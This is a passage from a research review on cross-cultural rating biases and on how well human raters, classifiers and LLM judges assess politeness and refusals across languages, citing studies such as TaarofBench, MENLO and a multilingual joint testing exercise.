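The best-known evidence comes from Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*. They gave 57 seven-point questions about school and daily life to 5,162 students in their eleventh year of school. These are the shares of answers that fell at the midpoint and at the ends, calculated from their averages:

| Students in | Midpoint (4) | Either end (1 or 7) |
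|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30% | 23% |
| Taiwan | 26% | 22% |
| Canada | 22% | 23% |
| United States | 21% | 26% |

The East Asian students chose the midpoint of the scale more often, but they used the ends about as much as the Canadians did. Only the Americans stood out in their use of the ends. Chen and colleagues call these differences small. That is fair for the ends, where country explains about 2% of the variation between students, but less so for the midpoint, where it explains about 10%.

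They then checked whether these habits had distorted their comparisons. First they merged 1, 2 and 3 into one answer and 5, 6 and 7 into another, which removed the effect of avoiding the ends of the scale. Then they dropped the midpoint. Japanese and American students had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions, and they still differed on 46 after the first step and 47 after the second. An overall index of differences between the four groups (eta-squared) was .20 at first, .22 after the first step and .20 after the second. Response style mattered most where the real differences were small. For Canada and the United States, the number of questions with significant differences fell from 27 to 16.

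This makes the extreme habit in the invented example unlikely. Japanese students used the ends of the scale for 23% of their answers, whereas a rater who held group A's opinions but gave group B's scores would never use them. A habit as strong as the one Chen and colleagues found might explain part of the drop from 3 points to 1, but probably not all of it. The students were answering questions about school, though, and people may score other people's manners differently.

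Other countries don't divide neatly into East and West either. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes a study of 26 countries. Japanese respondents chose the middle of the scale most often and were the least likely to agree with statements. Respondents in China also favoured the middle but rarely disagreed, and the pattern in India and Malaysia was nearly the opposite of China's. People in most Latin American countries agreed more readily than northern and western Europeans did.

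This may be relevant to the ten-country chatbot experiment described earlier, in which people in Brazil, Mexico and India rated the same chatbot as more humanlike than people in Germany and Japan did. Harzing's results would predict the same split if the difference came from some people's tendency to give higher scores. The match is only suggestive, because the experiment's scale didn't ask people how much they agreed with a statement.

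Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style change with the format of the question, so researchers can't use the same correction for a country in every study. A correction from a five-point survey about work may not suit a seven-point scale of politeness.

### Judging by local standards

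People may also compare what they see with what is normal around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. For example, two men of different heights may both call themselves "average" because each is typical of his own country, so their answers don't show the difference in height.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes how much this effect matters. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, their average ratings of their own social status should be unrelated to national wealth. The preprint reports that people in richer countries rated their status higher. This is good evidence that local comparisons don't erase every difference between countries, but they could still shrink some.

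It isn't clear that comparing with local norms is an error in rating politeness, as it is in rating height, which has a value in centimetres that the answers should reflect. If a rater calls a refusal "fairly polite" because people around her usually refuse more bluntly, she has reported the local norm, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The comparison misleads them only if they treat her score as a measure of the wording itself.

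### Rankings and standardised scores

The simplest way to remove response style is to ask for a ranking. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings with rankings among business students in 16 countries, plus four more countries for some of the analysis. The students rated the importance of job features, such as high earnings. They also read short workplace scenarios and ranked their three favourite solutions out of seven. In one scenario, a superior makes a technical mistake in front of clients. The options included correcting the superior politely, taking the blame, and doing nothing because any action would make the superior lose face.

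Americans' answers were closest to those of the Irish, Canadians and British in the rankings, but closest to those of Malaysians, Turks and Thais in the ratings. Harzing and colleagues attribute the second grouping to similar scoring habits. The rankings and ratings were about different subjects, which could explain some of the contrast. Using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one also reduced the differences between countries in how much they used the middle and ends of the scale, but had less effect on the habit of agreeing.

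A ranking would not show any difference between groups A and B, since both put the soft refusal first. It also would not show whether people found either refusal acceptable, because someone who dislikes both still has to put one first.

Researchers who already have ratings can standardise them by subtracting each rater's average from her scores and dividing by her standard deviation, which measures how widely her scores spread. In the invented example, a typical rater in group A averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so her 6 and 3 become +1 and −1. A typical rater in group B also averages 4.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, so her 5 and 4 become +1 and −1 too. Standardising removes the difference between the groups, and it would do so even if group B really did care less about softening.

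To avoid this, researchers need to calculate each rater's average and spread from many items unrelated to the question. Harzing and colleagues similarly warn that standardising may remove real differences, and that it suits only questionnaires covering many subjects. Raters could first score about 20 responses for qualities such as length and clarity, and researchers could use those scores to adjust their politeness scores.

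### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions that everyone rates alongside what researchers want to measure. In a health survey, people might rate their own mobility and then that of an invented man who can walk 200 metres but struggles with stairs. If people in one country give this man lower scores, researchers infer that they have stricter standards and adjust those people's self-ratings to account for this.

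The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignette as to themselves, and that everyone sees the vignette as describing the same level of health. The second assumption is a serious problem for politeness, because people in two countries may sincerely disagree about how polite a refusal in a vignette is. Adjusting for that disagreement would remove the norm the study set out to find. Vignettes about something else, such as response length, would avoid this, but they only help if people use the length scale the same way they use the politeness scale.

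### Tests of measurement invariance

If a survey has several questions about the same quality, researchers can test whether the questions work alike in each group. Suppose raters score a refusal on how polite, respectful, considerate and friendly it is. The usual model treats each answer as partly the result of one underlying impression:

**answer = starting point + strength × impression + error**

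The starting point is the answer someone would give if their impression were zero, and the strength is how much the answer rises as the impression improves. Measurement invariance means that these numbers are the same in both groups. Researchers normally test it in stages, checking first that the same questions belong together, then that the strengths match, and then that the starting points match. They can safely compare the groups' averages only if the last check passes.

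For example, people in group B might see friendliness as separate from politeness, and even slightly at odds with it. The friendliness question would then have a different strength in group B, and the test should detect it. This test is the best available check for a question that two groups understand differently.

It is much worse at detecting a habit that affects every question equally. If people in group B score everything one point lower, all four answers drop together, just as they would if the refusal had made a worse impression. Differences in style can also cause false alarms. In simulations, *MIMIC approach to assessing differential item functioning* (Jin and Chen, 2019) found that when one group used the ends of the scale more, standard tests flagged more sound questions as faulty and missed more of the faulty ones.

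Researchers can account for response style in their statistical model, but they have to choose how to define it. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, compared two common models and found that they represent extreme responding in substantially different ways. A finding about politeness that appears under only one of these models is weak evidence of a different norm.

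### One text or matched translations?

These remedies all deal with how people answer. Researchers also have to decide whether to show everyone the same text, usually in English, or give each group a version in its own language.

When all raters read the same English text, they see the same apology and hedge. But some are reading in a second language and may not know that "I'm afraid I can't" is a routine formula. Only people with good English can take part, and they may not be typical of their country.

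The language of a survey can also change people's answers. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave students in 14 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language, assigned as randomly as possible. She looked at the 106 comparisons where students answering in their own language had differed from British students. The language of the questionnaire made a significant difference in 46 of them, and in 42 of those the answers in English had moved towards the British ones.

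Some of that movement is probably a statistical artefact. Harzing selected comparisons where the native-language answers were unusually far from the British ones, so a second group of students would tend to answer more like the British by chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain so many significant differences. In the later study of rankings and ratings, an index of differences between countries was also 46% lower in English on five-point scales and 32% lower on seven-point ones. Researchers who use only English may therefore underestimate how much countries differ. These students answered questions about themselves, so the effect on ratings of an assistant's refusal could be larger or smaller.

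Matched translations let people judge a response in the language they would normally use. But a translator can't keep the wording fixed. Someone translating "I can't write that" into Japanese, for example, has to choose between casual and formal verb endings. A correct translation can also sound foreign. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says "Good question!" in Korean, which is grammatical but awkward because it follows English habits of conversation. Korean raters might mark it down for being awkward, and researchers could mistake this for a dislike of praise.

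Scale labels can also change in strength when they are translated. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people put numbers on how strong such labels sounded. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while the equivalent Japanese labels scored 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who avoids the equivalent of "good" may therefore just be avoiding a stronger word.

The two designs have different weaknesses, so a careful study would use both. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual people in Japan to read the refusals in English or Japanese. They could also ask several local writers for soft and blunt refusals that give the same information, so the result doesn't depend on one translator's choices. If Japanese raters differed from Americans in the same direction on both the English text and the local versions, translation would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

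### Disagreement within one country

Even people who share a country and a language often disagree about politeness. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 25,042 politeness ratings by 506 people in the United States, sampled to match the population by sex, age and race. The raters imagined receiving an email from a colleague and scored it from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). Some emails came from the energy company Enron, and the others were versions people had rewritten to sound more polite.

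Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. This measure is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The raters did notice the rewriting, though, giving the original emails an average of 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6.

The differences between groups of Americans were smaller than this 0.8-point effect:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
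| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | +0.08 |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| College degree | High school | −0.15 |
| Women | Men | −0.04 |

Pei and Jurgens report most of these as statistically significant, and argue that researchers should treat them as valid differences in view, not as mistakes. But their analysis accounted for differences between emails and not between individual raters. Each person rated about 50 emails, so one generous rater adds about 50 high scores to her group. The analysis counts these scores as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The scores also rise and fall irregularly with age, which suggests that some of the differences reflect who happened to be in each group.

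These results also don't show whether the groups have different norms or different scoring habits. In another part of the project, people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and Black participants again gave higher scores than Asian participants. Black participants may have found the emails more polite and the comments more offensive, but a general tendency to choose higher numbers would produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether the rewriting raised some groups' scores more than others'.

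### Separating countries from individuals

A multilevel model can estimate these sources of variation together. For the two refusals, it would look roughly like this:

**rating = overall average + country + rater + wording + (country × wording) + remainder**

The country term measures whether raters in one country give higher scores overall, and the rater term measures whether an individual does. The wording term measures the effect of softening across all countries. The term in brackets shows whether softening has a larger effect in one country than in another, a test missing from the experiment with the robot and the chocolates. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used similar models on safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, with 60 to 104 raters for each. The models accounted for how ratings by the same person, or of the same conversation, tend to be alike.

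Researchers still can't tell from such a model why softening has a smaller effect in group B. Raters in that group may care less about softening, or they may use a narrower range of the scale, so researchers need to combine the model with one of the other remedies. A study of two countries also can't show that culture is the cause, since the countries differ in many other ways.

The number of raters matters as much as the model. In the Persian and English study, the 0.95-point gap in ratings of the rude waiter has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With three raters per group, as in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, the standard error would have been about 1.1 points, larger than the gap.

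### Is nationality a good stand-in for culture?

A real difference between groups can be little help in predicting any one rater's scores. First language explains only about 10% of the variation in the scores for the waiter. In many language tasks, demographic and similar characteristics also explain less than 10% of the variation in people's ratings, according to *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024).

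Countries also contain several cultures, so a national sample's answers can depend on which part of the population it comes from. In Harzing's 26-country study, Malaysians of Chinese descent used scales differently from Malays, and mostly fell between Malays and people in China. In the study of rankings, the American students came from El Paso, on the Mexican border, and the researchers suggest this partly explains why their answers were fairly close to Latin American ones.

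People who share a language may not share norms. Oh and colleagues criticize using nationality as a proxy for culture, and cite research in which people from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. They also warn against treating one view as typical of a country. Many Americans discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, but many others put public safety first.

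Nationality is a good starting point because it is easy to record, but to explain a difference, researchers have to measure the norm they think is responsible. The Persian study attributed its results to respect for people of higher standing. If that is right, Persian speakers who feel this respect more strongly should be more forgiving of a blunt boss than other Persian speakers, and the same should hold among English speakers.

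Chen and colleagues suspected that individualism leads people to use the ends of a rating scale, so they asked students in Japan, Taiwan and the United States how individualistic they were. Within each country, the more individualistic students did use the ends more, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.24. These correlations are weak, but they support the explanation better than a difference between three countries' averages could.

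## Can automated judges recognise politeness and refusal outside English?

Automated judges can replace human raters in comparisons between countries only if they work in many languages. In English, GPT-5.5 agreed closely with Li and colleagues' coders on which refusals contained an apology. In other languages, a judge might misread the words, or read them correctly but apply the norms of English speakers.

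### Learning politeness from rated requests

Before researchers could ask a chatbot whether a sentence was polite, they built classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "polite" and "impolite". They collected short messages, had people score them for politeness, and trained a model to predict the scores. The messages were usually requests, because a request imposes on the hearer and so gives the person asking a reason to be polite.

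This work dealt mostly with English until *TyDIP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) added Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. It used requests that Wikipedia editors wrote to each other in those languages, because translation might lose the politeness. In a typical English request, an editor is "somewhat puzzled" by a change and asks, "Could you please explain your rationale for the change?"

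They followed the same steps in each language:

1. Three native speakers scored each of 500 requests from −3 (very impolite) to +3 (very polite).
2. The researchers standardised each person's scores, then averaged the three.
3. They labelled the top quarter of the requests polite and the bottom quarter impolite, and dropped the rest.
4. They tested whether a model could tell the two quarters apart.

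The main model could process all nine languages but was trained to judge politeness only on English requests. It was right 89% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other languages, ranging from 67% in Russian to 87% in Hindi, compared with 50% for random guessing. Native speakers were right about 90% of the time and beat the model by at least 10 percentage points in six of the nine languages.

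Some signs of politeness therefore carry over from English. But the task was easier than judging everyday messages, because the researchers had left out the half of the messages that people found neither especially polite nor especially rude.

The choice of annotators may also have helped the model. Srinivasan and Choi asked candidates to score a few requests on which an English-trained classifier was very confident, and rejected anyone whose scores differed greatly from its predictions. Researchers who knew the language checked some of these predictions, but only for four of the nine languages. In the other five, a candidate could have been rejected for having a different idea of politeness from the English one.

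Translating everything into English first left the main model's average almost unchanged, at 80%, and lowered GPT-3's from 71% to 67%. People agreed with each other more about requests in their own language (average correlation 0.46) than about English ones (0.36). This is another reason to be wary of studies in which everyone reads the same English text.

The researchers standardised the scores within each language, so a Korean request labelled "polite" is polite only relative to other Korean requests. The dataset therefore can't show whether Korean editors are politer than Russian ones. It also contains no refusals or criticism.

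### Polite words that break a Persian norm

In taarof, the ritual politeness of Iran, people often don't mean literally what they say. Hosts repeat their offers, guests decline at first, and people play down the compliments they receive. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who ends a ride with "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank the driver and leave without paying, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying.

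Gohari Sadr and colleagues turned such situations into a test called TaarofBench. Each of its 450 role-play scenarios specifies the place, the two people's roles, some background, the user's opening line and how the other person should respond. They took the expected responses from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them.

About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, if an employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone at a meeting, the chief executive should accept a cup, because declining could seem disrespectful. A model therefore can't do well by declining everything.

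GPT-4 received the scenario, the response and the written expectation, and judged only whether the response met the expectation, so it needed no knowledge of Iran. Its judgments matched a human check on 47 of 50 responses.

| | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
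| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Each group had 11 people, and each person responded to 30 scenarios. Heritage speakers are usually people who learned Persian at home while growing up in another country. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian text. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's best models can do.

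Someone who took every offer at face value would do badly in the first column and well in the second, so the models' high scores there are weak evidence that they can identify when to be direct. The native speakers did well in both columns, but they departed from the written expectation in almost one in five scenarios that called for taarof.

The models did much better when Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. Where taarof was appropriate, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 points, DeepSeek's by 32, Claude's by 25, Llama's by 13 and Dorna's by 11. The English results evidently understated the models' grasp of taarof, even though the English prompts set the scene in Iran. Presumably the judge then had to read Persian too, and a check of 50 responses is too small to show whether it did so as well as in English.

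Examples and training also helped. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 105 scenarios that they had kept out of its training:

| Llama 3 | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 63% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 58% | – |
| After training on example responses | 59% | 78% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse responses | 79% | 70% |

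Training on pairs brought the model close to the native speakers' 82%. But GPT-4 had written some of the training examples and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 recognises as taarof. In one scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema and one offers to pay. The trained model insists on paying instead, saying "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do." Gohari Sadr and colleagues list this as a success. The response insists on paying, as the written expectation requires, but it refers to a guest at home when the friends are at a cinema.

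A response can also meet the expectation for a bad reason. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but said that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". The norm in this scenario is the same for men and women. A judge that checks only whether the model declined would pass this response, although an Iranian colleague might well find it offensive.

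Polite Guard, a politeness classifier published by Intel, classified 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of all the responses met Persian expectations. Even if every response that met them was among those classified as polite, at least half of the responses classified as polite did not meet Persian expectations.

In one of them, a colleague offers some lunch and the model replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The classifier correctly judged the wording polite, but under taarof the model should not have accepted at once. Polite Guard measures politeness on Leech's absolute scale, while taarof depends on his relative one. These responses were in English, so better Persian would not have helped the classifier.

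All of these scenarios have the model play a person, such as a passenger or an employee, so they don't show whether Iranians want taarof from an AI assistant.

### Refusals that sound like acceptance

Models can make the same kind of mistake when they interpret what other people say. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Hindi example, a woman answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try"). Hindi speakers recognise this as a polite no, but models predicted that she would come.

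The models also made the opposite error. In a Malayalam example, a young person at a wedding accepts money from an older relative while saying it wasn't necessary. The models took this for a real rejection, although the words are part of the ritual of accepting.

One native speaker wrote the items for each language and the whole team reviewed them, so the right answers depend on very few people's judgement. The test also covered what people say to each other, not assistants' responses. Still, a judge that mistakes "I'll try" for a yes would probably mislabel an assistant's refusal phrased the same way.

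### The joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with people on assistants' own responses. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using translated requests, many of them about crimes or private information. The Japanese team dates its part to the period up to February 2025, so both models are now old.

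A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, which mainly meant safe, and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then answered the same two questions.

Farsi, the variety of Persian spoken in Iran, shows most clearly how the manner of a refusal can affect an automated judge. English refusals often began with "I cannot", whereas Farsi refusals often gave an explanation before saying that the model couldn't fulfil the request. Only 3% of the English refusals that Li and colleagues collected put an explanation first. The judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the response, and frequently overlooked even explicit ones in the middle. In Brown and Levinson's terms, an explicit refusal is on record wherever it appears, so the judge didn't need to interpret culturally specific hints to recognise these.

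Other Farsi responses refused without saying so. When someone asked about creating malware, one model's English response called this unethical and discussed ethical software development instead. Its Farsi response only gave general information about software development. A user could easily think the model had misunderstood the question.

The rate at which the judge and people disagreed varied widely by language. It was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). It was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and no more than 5% in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay.

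These figures include disagreements about safety, so they don't measure how well the judge recognised refusals. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. People marked these responses as unacceptable, but the judge often accepted them because of the warning.

At least in French, refusals were harder to judge than acceptability. The French team reported that the judge and the annotators disagreed in 3% of cases about whether a response was acceptable, and in 8% of the ordinary requests about whether it was a refusal.

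The Japanese team published enough detail to show what kind of mistakes the judge made. These are the combined results for both models on 400 requests:

| 800 responses to Japanese requests | Number according to people | Number the judge also found |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 376 | 217 (58%) |
| Unacceptable responses | 111 | 52 (47%) |

The judge missed two in five of the refusals that people identified, and it never labelled a response as a refusal when people hadn't. An overall agreement rate can hide these misses. The judge agreed with people about refusal on 80% of the responses, but a judge that never recognised any refusal would have agreed on 53%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.59.

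The true disagreement may be even larger. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's answers while they worked, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

### Was it politeness that confused the judge?

In their summary, Vij and colleagues link the manner of these refusals to culture, stating that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection because speakers would find it impolite. This is the annotators' interpretation. The researchers didn't ask speakers how polite they found the responses, or compare the models' refusals with refusals written by people.

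The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. One of the French team's examples opens with "I cannot provide legal advice", which is as direct as most English refusals. The Korean team illustrates its point with a question about whether trademark law is unfair to small creators, which an assistant has little reason to refuse in any language. The Farsi observations come from a single annotator.

Kiswahili doesn't fit the pattern either. The judge missed an explicit refusal that began with *Samahani, siwezi* ("sorry, I can't"). Overall, though, it labelled more Kiswahili responses as refusals than people did, whereas in Japanese it labelled fewer.

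In the Japanese test, the requests were in Japanese, but 62% of the outputs were in English. Some of the refusals that the judge missed were therefore probably in English, and Japanese manners are unlikely to explain why it missed those.

The annotators may also have defined refusal differently. The written criteria required an "outright refusal", which fits poorly with a response that only steers the user elsewhere. The Cantonese team described responses that offered legal alternatives without confronting the user as implicit refusals, while the Mandarin team marked similar responses as not being refusals. Korean reviewers disagreed considerably with each other, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again. A judge can't match people who use different definitions, so the rates of disagreement don't reliably show in which languages refusals are hardest to recognise.

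A simpler explanation for the two clearest kinds of error could be that the judge relies heavily on the opening of a response. It would then miss a refusal that comes after an explanation and accept harmful instructions that come after a warning. Researchers could test this by moving the same refusal from the beginning to the end of a response, in both English and Farsi. If the judge missed the late refusal in both languages, the order of the response would explain the error, whatever the cultural origin of that order.

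Even a judge that got both questions right would miss some differences in manner. When a request was about denying girls an education, the English response strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi response said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. Annotators gave both the same label, acceptable, as the guidelines required, although the Farsi annotator worried that the response's mildness could reinforce the belief.

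### Which qualities can a judge track?

Newer comparisons suggest that automated judges agree with people most on general tone and on cultural norms they are given in writing. They agree less on whether a response sounds natural and fits the local setting, particularly when they must rely on their own knowledge of the culture.

In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave their judge knowledge about the user's culture. They simulated users from ten regions of East and Southeast Asia who ask an assistant for practical help over several turns. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel about a tea ceremony for his child's wedding. The assistant receives only the father's messages, while the judge also receives criteria for success and failure and a list of taboos, such as burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet.

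Tan and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators and concluded that it is a sufficient substitute for them. This is consistent with TaarofBench, where GPT-4 was also given a written expectation and agreed with people on 94% of the responses checked.

But a judge with an answer key is limited by the quality of that key. The criteria in *CultureConverse* draw on Wikipedia passages and a curated list of 962 taboos, and they mostly concern the content of the advice. The assistant is scored for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but not politeness. The result is therefore better evidence that a judge can check advice about a wedding than that it can tell whether a refusal would offend the father.

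Chorna (2026), in *SPLIT*, used judges that had no such key. Three models responded to 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement from home and tension, in English and Ukrainian. A jury of three other models, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every response from 1 to 5. A native Ukrainian speaker scored 300 of the 3,000 responses.

| Quality | Correlation between the jury and the person |
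|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.20 |
| Naturalness | 0.15 |
| Cultural grounding | −0.10 |

A correlation of 0.20 is very weak, and the one for cultural grounding isn't reliably different from zero. The averages for cultural grounding show the conflict more clearly:

| Model | Person, English | Person, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
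| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The person rated Gemini and Llama much lower in Ukrainian than in English, while the jury rated them higher. Chorna suggests that the jury rewarded grammar and structure, whereas the person noticed translated phrases and clichés. The naturalness scores fit this explanation. The person's average for Llama fell from 3.92 in English to 2.16 in Ukrainian, while the jury's fell only from 3.73 to 3.58.

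However, only one person did the rating, so nobody knows how closely a second Ukrainian speaker would have agreed. People also disagree about politeness. When Srinivasan and Choi's annotators scored requests in their own language, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.46.

Chorna's correlations also combine both languages. The jury scored cultural grounding higher in Ukrainian than in English, while the person mostly scored it lower. This reduces the correlation even if they agreed about which Ukrainian responses were better. The jury and the person ranked the three models in the same order in Ukrainian on all three qualities, with DeepSeek first and Llama last. In English, their rankings differed on all three. The jury was a poor guide to how much quality fell from English to Ukrainian, but it may have been a reasonable guide to which model was best in Ukrainian.

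*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) offers much broader evidence, with pairs of responses to 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese. At least three people scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84), probably because they had detailed instructions and had passed screening tests.

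Whitehouse and colleagues broke the results down by quality. These scores are for one small judge, Qwen3-4B, before any special training. They measure how well it matched the marks people gave (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect).

| Quality | What people judged | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Whether the response is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 43.1 |
| Local tone | Whether its expressions and manners suit the place | 32.8 |
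| Fluency | Whether it is clear, coherent and grammatical | 32.2 |
| Local facts | Whether it is correct and complete for the place | 22.5 |

Local tone is the closest of these to politeness. One prompt is about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a particular country. The judge did about ten points worse on local tone than on general tone. Part of this gap may be because people's marks for general tone varied more, which probably made good and bad responses easier to tell apart.

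Judges also did better when they marked both responses together. Whitehouse and colleagues checked how often eight models' marks agreed with people on which response was better, or that the two were tied. The models matched people on 37–45% of the pairs when they marked one response at a time, and on 50–59% when they marked the two side by side. Guessing among the three outcomes would give about 33%. A researcher using a judge to assess a refusal would therefore be wise to include an alternative wording for comparison.

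Training improved the judges further. The best one matched people's preferences on 63% of the pairs and agreed with human marks about as well as the annotators did. But a judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained only on English data did worse across the 47 varieties than before training. Srinivasan and Choi's classifier transferred from English fairly well, but it only had to separate the politest requests from the rudest.

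Results also differed greatly between languages. A trained version of the small judge matched people's preferences on 82% of pairs in Turkish and 38% in Bengali. Each variety had only about 38 test pairs, so the figure for any one language could easily be off by 15 points, but errors of that size are too small to explain the 44-point gap.

The errors matter more if developers use a judge as a reward model. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small assistant to please one of their judges, and then had a different judge and human raters compare it with the original assistant in ten languages:

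| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| New version won | 70% | 56% |
| New version lost | 10% | 35% |
| Average improvement, on the 1-to-5 scale | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The judge and the people both found an improvement, so the training had worked to some extent, but the judge's estimate was more than twice as large. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges favour a caricature of how native speakers write. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have thought the new assistant was worse in only one comparison in ten, when people preferred the old one in more than a third.

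## Can an assistant fit its manner to the user's culture, and should it?

Suppose Ana lives in Bangkok and asks an assistant to check a project plan with mistakes in it. To criticize the plan as a considerate Thai colleague might, the assistant needs three abilities. It has to know the norm, for example that people in Thailand tend to avoid direct criticism. It has to notice that the norm applies, which means working out that Ana is in Thailand, shares the norm and wants a machine to follow it. Then it has to write a criticism that fits the norm. A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others.

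### Do models know the norms?

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates by four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with the results of a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Between them, the participants had rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations. The models estimated each society's average ratings.

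The models understated the differences between societies, with estimates that varied less than half as much as the real ratings. They were also often wrong about which societies were stricter. The correlations between estimated and real ratings averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences over things they find vulgar.

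Asking the models in the local language helped a little. But none of them found the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia when asked in either English or Arabic. Participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The ratings were closer to the models' estimates for the United States than to Americans' actual survey answers, which they didn't match especially well.

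Most of the survey's participants were students, which could have made the models look worse than they are, but GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked to estimate students' ratings. A more important limit is that the survey covered whether people should do something at all, not how they should word a refusal.

### Do models use what they know?

Models are better at noticing a user's background than at using it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which the user indirectly reveals their country, for instance by mentioning a thermometer they bought from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asks, for example, what temperature a picture shows, and the model should answer in that country's usual units.

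After one clue, the best models identified the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they almost always did, but they used that country's units much less often. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models used the right units almost as often as they identified the country. Without that instruction, they had information about both the user's country and its units but didn't connect the two.

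Units of measurement are an easy case, which is why Miao and colleagues chose them. France has standard units, and a French user is unlikely to mind Celsius. Knowing that a user is French helps much less in deciding how to refuse a request. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) points out that giving a model cultural knowledge doesn't settle which norms apply to a situation.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested action more directly in *The Culture Within*, using 9,261 scenarios based on a guide to customs in 75 countries. In the Thai example, which comes from their test, a colleague has presented a plan with several errors, and the expected advice is to point them out indirectly. Three small and medium-sized models either chose between two options or wrote their own advice.

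| What the model knew | Chose the expected behaviour | Advised it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The country and the true norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| The country and a false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

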